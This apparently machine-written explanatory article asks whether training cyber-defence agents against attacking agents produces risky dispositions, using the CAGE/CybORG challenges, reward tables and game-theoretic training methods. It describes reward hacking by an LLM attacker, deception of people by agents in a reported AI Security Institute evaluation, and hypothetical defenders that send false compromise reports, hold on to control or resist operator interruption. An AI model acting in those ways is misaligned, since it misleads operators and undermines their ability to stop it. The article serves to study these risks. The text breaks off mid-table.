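# Does Training Against Attacking Agents Give Defensive Cyber AI Risky Dispositions?

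## Autonomous cyber defenders and what counts as a risky disposition

An autonomous cyber defender is a program that watches a computer network for intruders and chooses by itself how to respond. Its ability to respond sets it apart from an intrusion detector, a distinction that *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) makes central to the field. Researchers mostly build these defenders with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, and train them in simulated contests where one program attacks a network and another protects it. The worry is that these contests could also give a defender a tendency to use too much force, mislead, take control of more than the job needs, or carry on when told to stop.

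A typical incident in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition in defending a simulated military base, might begin when an office worker opens a phishing email, giving an attacker a foothold on the worker's machine. The defender receives an alert and restores the machine to a known good state, which puts it out of service for five steps of simulated time. Restoring the machine removes the attacker but also interrupts the worker's tasks, and the defender loses points for each attempt at work that fails.

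The defender did nothing wrong there by accepting a loss to end an intrusion, as human responders do. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that, outside the laboratory, scripted playbooks already isolate or reimage machines without human involvement, but they know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

### How a defender learns

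In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in steps. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cyber version. The observation is a list of selected facts, such as one bit per host (a computer on the network) showing whether a compromise has been detected there. The actions are high-level commands such as scan, deny or restore. Experts set the reward by hand, perhaps giving −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for leaving things alone.

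The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does, usually in the form of a probability for each available action. An episode is one complete game, which ends after a fixed number of steps or when some condition holds. Training pushes the policy towards a high discounted return over the episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.99, so a penalty 100 steps later still has about 37 per cent of its full weight. Training lasts 500,000 steps, or 2,500 games of 200 steps each. Over those games the algorithm makes actions that led to better returns more probable, but the policy gets no information about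 why those actions were good.

In the phishing episode, restoring the machine can lose the defender far fewer points than leaving the attacker alone. In its headquarters network, CAGE 4 deducts 1 point for each failed attempt at local work and 3 for each act of disruption that the attacker completes. If the worker tries to work on every step, restoring the machine loses 4.9 discounted points for failed work, plus 1 point that the simulator deducts for the Restore itself (Rice and colleagues found this deduction in the simulator; the published reward tables omit it). If the attacker, left alone, would take ten steps to take over the machine and then disrupt it every second step, twenty times in all, the defender would lose about 45 discounted points.

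In the same invented scenario, if the defender cannot tell an intruder from a false alarm and has no other response available, restoring a machine gives the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a real intruder exceeds about 13 per cent. A defender that restores machines that are probably clean may therefore be maximizing its expected reward.

### The players, CybORG and the CAGE challenges

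Researchers in the field name agents by colour. A red agent attacks the network, a blue agent defends it, and green agents stand in for legitimate users. Hicks and colleagues warn that without green agents, a blue agent may learn policies that succeed at defence but badly disrupt normal traffic. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the defender and is entitled to stop or change it, has no colour. The action list of CAGE 4 covers red, blue and green agents and includes no order from an operator.

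Most red agents in this research are scripted attackers that follow fixed rules and do not learn. In self-play, both sides learn, so each trains against an opponent whose behavior keeps changing.

The most used simulator is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. In *CybORG*, Baillie, Standen and colleagues (2020), mostly Australian defence scientists, were already considering red and blue agents that co-evolve. They wanted to protect systems in isolated or contested places, where skilled operators may be neither present nor able to connect remotely. This raises a concern about interruption, because nobody may be available to stop an agent. A year later, Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021), in *CybORG*, described a version with two levels of realism. The simulation models each action as a change in a table of facts about the network, which makes training fast. The emulation runs the same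 action as a real command on virtual machines.

The CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) challenges are competitions built on CybORG and run by a working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a forum through which the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share defence research (*The Technical Cooperation Program*, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, DSTG). The first challenge opened in August 2021 and drew four submissions. The second ran from April to July 2022. DSTG's *Call for Submissions* reports that it drew twenty submissions, while *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) reports eighteen, of which sixteen could be evaluated. Both challenges asked for a single defender of a small enterprise network. The third, which opened in September 2022, used a network of drones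 with several defenders. The fourth, from February to May 2024, gave five blue (defending) agents separate parts of a segmented military network.

CAGE 4 ranks entries by mean reward over 100 episodes against one scripted attacker. Entrants may train against any opponent, but the official score measures defence against an attacker that does not learn.

### Two kinds of defender

Most defenders in these games are small neural networks that choose from a fixed list of actions. The one that Mujtaba and colleagues train has two hidden layers of 256 units, which is tiny by current standards. At each step it chooses one of 178 actions in a modified version of CAGE 2, up from 145 in the original. In CAGE 4, a defender can inspect a host, plant a decoy (a fake service meant to mislead and expose an attacker), kill malicious processes, restore a host, and open or close traffic between zones. No action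 on the list edits a log, creates an account or blocks a shutdown. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) criticises CybORG for lacking the range of actions that human defenders have. This is a weakness for training, but it also puts a hard limit on the harm such a defender can do, whatever its policy has learned.

Language models can fill the same role. Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, turned CAGE 4's observations into text, cast the model as a cybersecurity expert and asked for an action and a reason in a fixed format. They did not train the model in the game or mention a game or reward in the prompt. The model's habits therefore came from its earlier training on text, and this was sometimes evident. For example, until the prompt defined the action Remove, the model treated it as disconnecting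 a host, but in CAGE 4 it means destroying malicious processes.

That model still chose from the CAGE menu. A language model that writes its own commands is limited instead by the permissions its operator grants, which could allow it to alter a log, open an account or send someone a message. Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026) relays a finding of the UK's AI Security Institute that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deceive real people during a cybersecurity evaluation. A CAGE defender could not have done this because it has no way to address a person. The agents were being tested and were not defenders trained in a red-blue contest, so the incident is not direct evidence about the effects of such training.

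Evidence about one kind of defender therefore transfers poorly to the other. A network that picks actions from a menu may have a clean record only because the menu contains no harmful actions. If a language model misbehaves as a defender, the cause may be its earlier training rather than its training against an attacker.

### What makes a tendency a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way that persists outside the situations seen in training. One alarming act in a log cannot establish a disposition, because a policy that assigns probabilities to actions will sometimes draw an unlikely one. The same defender on the same network can therefore behave differently from run to run. Rice and colleagues studied KEEP, one of two CAGE 4 defenders with public code and trained weights, and attribute 88.9 per cent of the variance in its episode scores to the policy's own random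 draws (uncertainty interval 71.6 to 99.8 per cent).

A reward-maximising habit is harder to tell from a disposition. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trained defenders on the CAGE 4 reward alone and found that they used Restore 311 to 430 times per episode on average, against a downtime budget of 50. Silva calls heavy restoring a sensible strategy for maximising reward in the simulator. To find out whether this habit is also a disposition, a tester has to put the defender where restoring no longer earns reward and see whether it continues. CAGE 2 has a suitable red agent for this test, called Sleep, which takes no offensive action. If a defender that was never trained against Sleep keeps restoring hosts against it, the habit has continued after the reason for it has gone. This could easily happen, because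 a policy usually stays fixed after training and no further reward corrects it.

Intention is a still stronger notion, because it implies that the agent represents an outcome and acts to bring it about. Researchers can measure what a network with two layers of 256 units does without deciding whether it has intentions. A language model's explanation of its action does not settle whether it has intentions either. The reason that Castro and colleagues collected with each action is also an output of the model, and it may not describe what produced the action.

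Two failures of training could leave a defender with a bad disposition. In reward hacking, the defender scores well on the reward without achieving the goal it stands for. If the reward penalises compromised hosts but ignores disruption to users, for example, a defender can score well by cutting everyone off. The designer's remedy is a better reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is right, but the defender competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. This might arise from the decoys in CAGE 4. Green agents never touch them, so in training every contact with a decoy comes from an attacker, and "clear hosts that hold intruders" and "clear hosts that touch decoys" earn the same reward. On a real network, an administrator's routine scan also touches the decoy, so a defender that had learned the second goal would take down the administrator's machine.

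Plain incompetence in a new setting is neither of these. When Standen and colleagues moved trained red agents from simulation to emulation, one failed because it never used an action needed to route its attack around a firewall. Its policy had probably overfitted to an artefact of the simulator. A defender with a misgeneralised goal would instead keep working, but towards the wrong end.

### Four tendencies and their innocent relatives

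Mujtaba and colleagues observe that researchers have rarely studied cyber defenders' behaviour beyond task performance. The working definitions below are phrased so that repeated runs of a defender could provide evidence for or against its having each disposition.

Aggression is force beyond what stopping the attack requires. CAGE 2 illustrates this fairly clearly, because two of its actions can clear an attacker from a host. Remove works only while the attacker lacks root access, meaning full control of the machine. Restore works even then, but is more disruptive. Restoring a host where the attacker had only limited access is therefore more force than necessary, according to the simulator's record of the network's true state. The defender does not see that record, though, and Rice and colleagues show that the same Restores earn different precision scores depending on whether they are judged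 by the true state or by the evidence in the defender's observations. Silva judges by the observations and counts a response without visible malicious evidence as a false positive. This seems the fairer standard for aggression, because a defender that restores a clean machine after a convincing alert has been fooled. If it repeatedly does so across episodes without any alert, it is using force without grounds. Restoring a host that the attacker fully controls is not aggressive, even though the user loses work then too, so lost work alone does not reveal aggression. Only the harm that stopping the attack did not require counts as needless disruption.

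Whether deception counts as a risky disposition depends on who is deceived. To deceive is to cause a false belief, and a decoy does this to the attacker by design, with the operator's approval. Kiely and colleagues class eight of CAGE 2's action types as deceptive on this ground. (For a scripted attacker, a "belief" is only an entry in its records, such as the verdict "legitimate" or "decoy" that a red agent's probe returns in CAGE 4.) Misleading a user, the operator or another defender is a different act, even if the technique is identical. Some of this can be tested even when defenders choose from a fixed set of actions, because certain CAGE 4 defenders can send each other 8-bit messages. Castro and colleagues propose a code in which two of the bits report how badly a subnetwork is compromised. A defender that learned to set those bits itself could report "no compromise" while its observation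 showed an intruder with administrator rights. One such message could be an error. But error becomes a poor explanation if the false reports occur mostly where they benefit the sender and become less frequent when the tester removes that benefit.

Incident response can look much like resource grabbing, which means taking more access, hosts, bandwidth or compute than the task needs. A defender that acquires administrator rights on a suspect machine or isolates a network zone gains control for a good reason. Whether it gives up that control afterwards is more revealing. In CAGE 4, a defender can block traffic to a zone and later allow it again, so a tester can check whether it reopens the zone once the attacker has gone and the mission's rules permit the connection. Leaving the zone shut is at most weak evidence of resource grabbing, since the defender may never have learned that reopening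 matters. The evidence is stronger if the defender gives up what is useless to it but keeps what widens its options. The CAGE action menu leaves little room for this behavior because it has no action for acquiring accounts or computing power.

Resistance to interruption is acting to prevent or undo an operator's stop, pause or override. A test needs paired runs that differ only in the operator's order, or in a warning that the order is coming, and it needs proof that the order arrived. In CAGE 4 no one can cancel an action once it has begun, and Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards any instruction sent to a defender that is still busy. If a supervisor tried to override a defender halfway through a Restore, the defender would carry on because the simulator had discarded the order. It is legitimate for a defender to restart its monitoring after an intruder kills it,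 or to reject a stop command that fails authentication, because intruders have every reason to switch a defender off and operators want one that survives the attempt. A defender therefore has to distinguish an operator's orders from an intruder's, and it has no opportunity to learn this in a game with attackers and users but no operator.

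## How attackers and defenders are trained against each other

A defender learns only from the games it plays, and the attacker determines much of what happens in them. Researchers set up these games in four main ways. They script the attacker, have the attacker and defender take turns learning, train the defender against a collection of attackers, or have one model play both sides. Many published CAGE defenders were trained against a scripted attacker, so their results do not come from self-play.

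### A scripted attacker

Here the blue agent plays batch after batch of games against an attacker that follows the same fixed rules. For the blue agent, the attacker is part of the environment, like the layout of the network.

The CAGE 4 attacker is simple enough to describe in a table of probabilities, which Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*. When the attacker has full control of a machine and has already searched from it for others, it chooses with equal probability between disrupting the machine's work and degrading its services. It never chooses to withdraw, and it keeps a permanent foothold in a contractor's network that no agent defends. A defender trained in this game sees quiet spells but never sees an attacker leave for good, so it could reasonably learn to treat every quiet network as one where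 an attack is about to resume.

Hemberg and colleagues point out that CAGE 4 trains only the blue team. Unless a researcher adds an attacker that learns, a habit such as the heavy restoring that Silva measured must come from the reward and the attacker's script, not from an arms race.

The usual complaint about scripted attackers is that defenders overfit to them. In *AI vs. AI*, a poster from the British consultancy Frazer-Nash, Miles argues that overfitting is especially dangerous for military networks, because a defender there may run where nobody can retrain it, against a well-funded opponent who is likely to use a new attack. Human experts are too scarce and expensive to supply enough varied attacks for training, but red agents that learn could, and they might also find attacks aimed at the defender itself. Hicks and colleagues collected the views of the 25 experts at a November 2025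 workshop, who also recommended co-evolution, in which each side adapts to the other.

### Attackers and defenders that take turns

The simplest form of co-evolution is alternating training. The researcher freezes the attacker and trains the defender until it stops improving, then freezes the defender and trains the attacker, and repeats. While it trains, the defender is learning a best response, the strategy that scores highest against the current attacker. Some systems update both sides at once, so each side's opponent keeps changing as it learns.

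A small invented game shows how this can go wrong. A company has a web server, a mail server and a backup server. The defender can guard one of them closely, and the attacker chooses one to attack. The table gives the attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss, so the game is called zero-sum.

| Defender guards | Attack on web | Attack on mail | Attack on backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 0 | 6 | 12 |
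| Mail | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Backup | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose neither side has yet learned to attack or guard the backup server. If the defender guards the web server, the attacker learns to attack mail. The defender then learns to guard mail, the attacker returns to the web server, and the pattern repeats indefinitely. Each new defender responds perfectly to the last attack but loses 6 points to the next one. This is a well-known failure of the method, called cycling. It matters for assessing a defender's dispositions because the deployed defender's behaviour depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

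Hemberg and colleagues looked for such dynamics in CAGE 4 by letting the red team learn too. They used evolutionary algorithms instead of reinforcement learning. These algorithms keep the best-scoring controllers and vary them at random. Each side had a population of ten controllers, and when both sides evolved, every red controller played every blue one. Co-evolution lowered both teams' best scores and made their scores fluctuate, compared with training one side against a fixed opponent. One of the four variants showed signs of oscillation.

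The co-evolved defenders faced attackers that had learned to beat them, so their lower scores do not show that they are worse. When only the blue team evolved, some randomly generated blue controllers already got the maximum score of 0, which suggests that these short, 75-step games were easy against the scripted attacker. Finding out which defenders are better would require testing both kinds against attackers that neither had met, which the study did not do. It also did not measure aggression or any of the other tendencies.

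Co-evolution could make a defender too quick to restore machines or more restrained, depending on which attacks the red agent discovers, so the direction is hard to predict. If the attacker gets faster, the defender loses more reward by waiting for firm evidence and may score higher by restoring machines on slight suspicion. But under the CAGE 4 rewards, as Hemberg and colleagues describe them, the red team also gains reward whenever a user's work fails, even if the blue team caused the failure. A learning attacker could therefore gain reward by setting off false alarms, and a defender trained against it would score higher by holding back.

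### Language models with real commands

A student project at Stanford University ran this kind of contest with language models. The attacker and the defender both used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, and worked on four deliberately vulnerable machines. A small neural network chose a target and a tool, and Qwen then wrote a real shell command. A filter blocked destructive or out-of-scope commands before they ran.

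The attacker received more reward as it got further into the network. Its position was worth 0.5 once it had leaked login details, 1.5 once it could run code on a target, 3.5 when it captured a file readable by an ordinary user, and 8 when it captured one that only an administrator could read. It received this reward only when it reached a new level. The defender received the negative of this reward, plus 0.4 to 0.5 for each class of vulnerability it closed. To discourage the defender from securing the network by switching it off, the attacker also received 0.4 for each required service that went offline.

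That penalty looks small. If switching off a service counts as closing one of its vulnerabilities, the defender gains at least as many points as it loses, and it may keep the attacker from reaching a level worth several points. A defender that took services down would then be acting in line with its reward. The trained defender often chose less disruptive repairs, such as disabling anonymous file access and correcting unsafe permissions, but it also deleted vulnerable web pages.

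The clearest reward hacking came from the attacker. It repeatedly ran harmless port scans because each valid command earned a small bonus. In another version, it leaked the login details, collected a bonus and stopped. The students had to shrink or remove these intermediate rewards before the attacker went on to capture an administrator's file. A defender could fail in the same way: if it earned a bonus for each alert it handled, it could learn to keep alerts coming instead of securing the network.

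After training, the attacker leaked login details in 71 per cent of episodes, compared with 5 per cent for the untrained model, and the share of the defender's commands that ran cleanly rose from 51 to 76 per cent. The students trained each configuration only once, so some of the difference could be luck. They also used a model with no reinforcement learning as the baseline. To isolate the effect of a learning opponent, they would have needed a defender trained for just as long against a scripted attacker.

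### A population of opponents

Cycling happens because each side learns to beat only its latest opponent. The double-oracle method avoids this by keeping the old strategies and training each side against a mixture of them. One round has three steps, which Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) set out in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*:

1. Take the strategies found so far and compute a Nash equilibrium among them, which is a pair of mixtures that neither side can improve on by changing its own.
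2. For each side, find the best response to the other side's mixture, drawing on every strategy in the full game.
3. Add any new best responses to the collection and start again.

In the server game, suppose the collection so far covers only the web and mail servers. At equilibrium, each side chooses between the two at random with equal probability, and the attacker gains 3 on average. The next step is to find each side's best response. The attacker adds the strategy of attacking the backup server, because it gains 12 whichever of the two servers the defender guards. The defender adds nothing, because guarding the backup server would lose 6 against an attacker that attacks only the web or mail server.

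These numbers also give the defender's exploitability, which is how much the attacker gains by switching to its best response:

exploitability = payoff from the best response − payoff from the current strategy = 12 − 3 = 9

In the next round the attacker always targets the backup server, and the defender learns to guard it. When the attacker can target all three servers, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to guard web and mail 20 per cent of the time each and backup 60 per cent. An attack on any server then gains 4.8 on average, so the attacker gains nothing by switching targets and exploitability is 0. The defender's expected loss rises from 3 to 4.8, although the defender is now much harder to exploit. This is why the lower scores of the co-evolved teams in CAGE 4 are hard to interpret.

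The double-oracle method eventually reaches an equilibrium of the whole game if the game is finite and zero-sum and each best response is exact. Nobody can compute exact best responses in a realistic network, so researchers train approximate ones by reinforcement learning. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) generalise the method in this way and also allow other rules for mixing the opponents. The equilibrium guarantee then depends on how good the learned responses are.

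Miles describes a framework of this type from the defence company BAE Systems. The framework trains successive generations of attackers and defenders, plays them against each other and uses the equilibrium to weight an ensemble of defenders. Exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50 on CAGE 2 and from 0.01938 to 0.0036 on another simulator, PrimAITE.

True exploitability can't be negative, because the attacker could always keep its current strategy and gain 0. The figure is negative here because the framework measures exploitability with a trained attacker that only approximates the best response, and in CAGE 2 that attacker did worse than the one already in use. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that one learning algorithm searched for a better attack and didn't find one. A longer search or a different algorithm might find one, so the poster's label for the result, "red unable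 to win", seems too strong.

An ensemble also makes dispositions harder to test. If an operator draws one defender from it for each episode, a member with a weight of 5 per cent has about a 36 per cent chance of never appearing in 20 test episodes. That member could be a defender that shuts down half the network. A tester would do better to examine each member separately, including those the equilibrium rarely uses.

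*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence of overfitting in a security game, though the game is very abstract. An attacker and a defender compete for one resource over 100 steps, and the owner earns 1 point per step. A player can do nothing, give up 1 point to check who owns the resource, or give up 2 to seize it. Neither player automatically learns of the other's moves. One defender trained against five scripted attackers in sequence. The best mixture-trained defender instead faced a mix of opponents that gave more weight to difficult ones. Against the five scripted attackers, the sequential defender averaged about 23 points and the mixture-trained one 31. Against new variants of those attackers, the sequential defender fell to 14 and the mixture-trained one scored 32.

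The attackers in these main experiments were all scripts, so these results also support using varied opponents, not self-play. They suggest that training against a population of attackers can discourage habits that only help against one of them. If a defender restores machines at a particular moment because one script always attacks then, that habit will lose it points against the other scripts.

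But the way training selects opponents can also create tendencies. Cadet and colleagues judged how difficult an attacker was by whether the defender owned the resource for long enough to count as the winner. When they raised the threshold from 50 to 70 per cent of the time, the defender's average ownership rose from 76 to 81 per cent, while its average reward fell from 31.1 to 27.4. The reward function had not changed, but the defender had learned to keep more control than its reward justified because the choice of opponents favoured control. In PoolFlip the resource rightfully belongs to the defender, so this is not resource grabbing, but a similar training schedule on a real network could have harmful effects.

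### What a zero-sum score leaves out

Exploitability measures only what the attacker can gain. Suppose the defender in the server game can also switch off all three servers. Every attack then gains 0, so the double-oracle method would pick this option as the defender's best response in the first round. The resulting defender would have an exploitability of 0, but the company would have no website or email.

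The method works as intended here, since the table doesn't include users' losses. Suppose the defender also lost points for the work users lose when it switches everything off. If that penalty were below 4.8 points, it would still switch everything off, because it would lose more on average by guarding the servers. Above 4.8, it would keep them running. So a designer who includes users' losses in the reward but sets the penalty too low gets the same behaviour as one who leaves them out.

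CAGE 4 penalizes the blue team when users' work fails and, in the version that Hemberg and colleagues describe, gives the red team whatever the blue team loses. The game therefore accounts for users while remaining zero-sum. The other solution is to drop the zero-sum assumption. *CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) simulates a network under attack from Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign against American infrastructure. The defender earns points for each job the network completes and loses points for compromised machines and for its own actions. The attacker's reward does not depend on users' work in the same way.

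Whether the game is scored as zero-sum can change which defender looks better. Lanier and Vorobeychik compared their equilibrium defender with one that scans every 7 days and resets everything every 30. Against the trained attacker, the equilibrium defender scored −14.7 and the scheduled one scored −442.2. The scheduled defender scored lower because resets throw away work and take machines out of service. But it would have won on a zero-sum score, because the attacker gained only 840 points against it and 1,328 against the equilibrium defender.

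Counting users' work in the reward can lead the defender to defend less. As Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of each job from 0.1 to 10, the defender scanned less often, and when they penalized defensive actions very heavily, it stopped defending altogether. A defender like this may do well on a test for needless disruption because it is neglecting its job, so any such test also has to measure how well the defender stops attacks.

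The "zero-sum" label can also mislead. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026) extend the method to networks of 10,000 devices with MetaDOAR, which adds a small neural network that picks out the few devices worth acting on. They describe the game as zero-sum, but the average payoff over both players was about 0.14 per device on a network of 1,000, and in a zero-sum game it would have to be 0. The experiments reuse CyGym's rewards, which probably explains the discrepancy. The figures, whose error bars come from only two training runs, show that the method scales but not that it produces a safer defender, because the average can also rise when the attacker does better.

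None of these scores accounts for an operator's orders. Including users' completed work in the reward does not change this, because an operator may order the defender to stop for reasons unrelated to that work. If an order to pause arrived during an attack, the defender would usually lose points by obeying it.

### One model on both sides

In the remaining arrangement, one model plays both attacker and defender. In each game, the model takes one role and a copy of it takes the other. The learning algorithm can then update a single set of weights using the results from both roles. This avoids training a second model and provides an opponent of roughly equal skill that improves whenever the defender does.

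PoolFlip suits this arrangement unusually well because attacker and defender have the same actions and rewards. Cadet and colleagues also trained the agent against earlier versions of itself alongside the scripted opponents, with each check now deducting only 0.1 points. As the agent adapted to its earlier versions, it did worse against the scripts. Two versions from different stages of training played to a stalemate, each checking constantly and retaking the resource as soon as it lost it. Self-play in this game made the agent overfit to opponents like itself, which training against a population is supposed to prevent. The researchers think self-play would help more in games with more actions.

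In CAGE 4 the attacker and defender have different actions, so a network shared between them would need a signal of which side it was on. For a language model, the prompt can supply that signal. A shared model has been rewarded for breaking into machines, stealing credentials and avoiding detection, whereas a defender with its own weights has been rewarded only for defending. The shared model retains what it learned as an attacker when it defends, and only the role signal indicates which behaviour is wanted. Even a perfect defensive reward would not remove this problem, because the unwanted behaviour would come from the model's training as an attacker.

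PoolFlip cannot show whether such behaviour carries over from one role to the other, because seizing the resource is the right move for both. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model only to defend and another copy to both attack and defend. They could then have each copy defend a network where attacking tools are available but the task does not require them.

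## What the CAGE games allow a defender to do and what they penalise

None of the CAGE games could support that experiment, because their defenders have no attacking tools. The defenders can only lose points, so a perfect score is 0, and the penalties determine which habits score best.

### CAGE 2: a flat charge for restoring

CAGE 2 takes place on a small office network. Kiely and colleagues divide it into user machines, the servers that support them, and a group of three operational hosts and one operational server that keep the network functioning. The attacker starts with full control of one user machine and never loses it.

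At each step the defender can do nothing or monitor the whole network. It can also choose one host and analyse it, remove malware from it, restore it or plant a decoy there. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) lists eight kinds of decoy, so there are 11 possible actions on each of 13 hosts. With the two general actions, the original game has 145 actions, none of which blocks traffic.

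Mujtaba and colleagues give the reward for each step as

reward = −0.1 × (H − 1) − S − B − 10 × I

H is the number of hosts the attacker has compromised, and S is the number of compromised servers. B is 1 if the defender restores a machine on that step, and I is 1 if the attacker carries out Impact, the action that disrupts a service. Subtracting 1 from H presumably excludes the permanent foothold, which the defender can do nothing about.

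The reward formula has no term for users' failed work. Only the 1-point penalty for Restore accounts for it, and that penalty is the same for an idle laptop as for a mail server the whole office depends on. A defender trained on this reward has a reason to restore less often, but no reason to prefer machines that are idle or times when few people are working.

The penalty for using Restore is also small compared with the penalty for a compromised server. Restoring a server improves the defender's score if it shortens the compromise by more than one step, while restoring an ordinary host must shorten it by more than ten. Remove has no penalty, but it fails if the attacker has full control of the machine. Suppose the defender cannot tell how much access the attacker has, and a failed Remove adds one step of compromise before the defender restores the machine anyway. To maximise its score on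 an ordinary host, the defender should try Remove first unless the chance of full control is above 91 per cent. On a server, it should restore immediately once that chance passes 50 per cent. The reward therefore favours the more disruptive response on servers, where disruption probably matters most.

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) warn in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* that rewards built from many such penalties can bias defenders towards riskier solutions. The simulator also does not always follow its own formula. Emerson and colleagues found that only certain kinds of exploit reliably trigger the penalty for a compromised host, that the defender's observations miss some intrusions, and that some decoys malfunction. One of these bugs may be the reason a defender trained in the original version neglects a particular host.

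### CAGE 3: retaking drones

The third challenge replaces the office with 18 drones that relay messages for people on the ground. Every drone carries malware in its firmware, which can wake at any time. Under the rules that Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2023) set out in *Canaries and Whistles*, the defending team loses 1 point for each message that meets a block, that the malware intercepts, that a drone drops for lack of bandwidth, or that has no route to its recipient. If the malware takes the whole swarm at step t of 500, the team loses a further 18 × (500 − t) points, as though every remaining message had failed. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would reward losing the swarm.)

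Defenders lose no points for the actions themselves, so a needless action lowers the score only if messages then fail. Even without malware, the team loses an average of 355 points per game from messages to unreachable drones. A poor score can therefore reflect much harm that the defenders did not cause.

One defender runs on each drone. It can do nothing, or remove an intruder with limited access from its own drone, which works 90 per cent of the time. It can also block traffic with any drone, allow it again, or use RetakeControl on any drone in the swarm. When the malware activates on a drone, it replaces the defender there, and only RetakeControl can reverse this. RetakeControl succeeds 75 per cent of the time and sets off a false alarm 15 per cent of the time. It also uses 10 of the 100 units of bandwidth that each drone along the route has per step.

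Going by the published description, a defender cannot use RetakeControl to take a drone away from another defender. It still looks like the action in the three games best suited to resource grabbing, since it gives one defender power over a machine where another is running. The rules do not restrict it to infected drones, but a healthy drone has no intruder to evict and is already under the blue team's control. Hicks and colleagues describe no other effect on a healthy drone.

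Misusing RetakeControl wastes bandwidth, but occasional misuse carries no penalty unless the malware is flooding the network. Users send 18 messages per step, and each message takes 1 unit of bandwidth from every drone on its route. Even if all 18 passed through the same drone, that drone could also handle eight needless RetakeControls and would start dropping messages only at the ninth.

A scripted defender that used RetakeControl on a random drone at every step averaged −8,309.7 points over 1,000 games, compared with −8,292.1 for a defender that did nothing. The gap is about the size of its standard error, so the constant retaking had no detectable effect. This is some evidence that retaking healthy drones is harmless, but not proof, because the script also retook infected ones and both scores are close to the minimum of −9,000. A cleaner test would run the same script with the malware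 switched off, so that any loss beyond the usual 355 points would come from needless takeovers.

A defender could still cause harm indirectly in two ways. It could cut off a healthy drone by responding to a false alarm with a block on the sender, or it could block a healthy drone outright, which lasts until it lifts the block or the game ends. In the experiments by Hicks and colleagues, a defender trained with a standard algorithm spread its choices over these actions much more evenly than their hand-written expert did. The trained defender scored −7,617.8, worse than a script that only cleaned its own drone. Its blocks and takeovers look more like a failure to learn than aggression.

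### CAGE 4: penalties by zone and mission

CAGE 4 is again set in an office and military network, and its actions take different amounts of time. TTCP lists one step for allowing or blocking traffic between zones, two for analysing a host or planting a decoy, three for Remove and five for Restore. Monitoring happens automatically.

The game has three phases. Phase 1 is preparation, Phase 2A is a mission in Deployed Network A, and Phase 2B is a mission in Deployed Network B. Each deployed network has a restricted zone and an operational zone. Each cell below lists three penalties. The first applies when a user's work on their own machine fails, the second when a user cannot reach a service, and the third when the attacker carries out Impact or a user reaches a compromised service.

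| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

These figures come from TTCP. Hemberg and colleagues print 3 instead of 1 for failed connections in Restricted Zone B during Phase 2B. The penalties for the two missions are also asymmetrical. A defender loses 1 point for an attacker's disruption in Restricted Zone B during mission A, but 3 points for one in Restricted Zone A during mission B. Either the discrepancy or the asymmetry could be a mistake, so anyone testing a defender's behaviour in those zones should check the penalties in the simulator's code.

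CAGE 4 improves on CAGE 2 by making the penalty for a defensive action depend on who needs the machine. Restoring an idle host incurs only a 1-point penalty, which TTCP's tables omit. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts this point even when it discards a Restore because the defender is busy. A defender that selects Restore on five consecutive steps could lose 5 points for a single restoration, so a tester cannot work out the number of restorations from the reward alone.

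### Restoring a machine or leaving it

How long must an intrusion last before it is worth restoring the machine? Let p be the chance, on each step, that a user tries to work on the machine, and L the penalty when that work fails. Let q be the chance on each step that the attacker causes a penalty there, and R the size of that penalty. If the intruder would otherwise stay for T steps, then

cost of restoring = 5pL + 1

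cost of leaving it = qRT

break-even time T = (5pL + 1) / (qR)

In Operational Zone A during its mission, L and R are both 10, so the break-even time is (50p + 1) / 10q. In headquarters, L is 1 and R is 3, which gives (5p + 1) / 3q.

A plausible value for q is 0.25. Each zone contains at most one attacker and Impact takes two steps, so Impact alone can cause a penalty at most every second step. The scripted attacker splits evenly between disrupting a machine and degrading its services, which halves that rate. If it holds several machines, q is lower for each.

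| Chance of user work per step (p) | Chance of attacker penalty per step (q) | Operational Zone A, mission A | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.4 steps | 2.0 steps |
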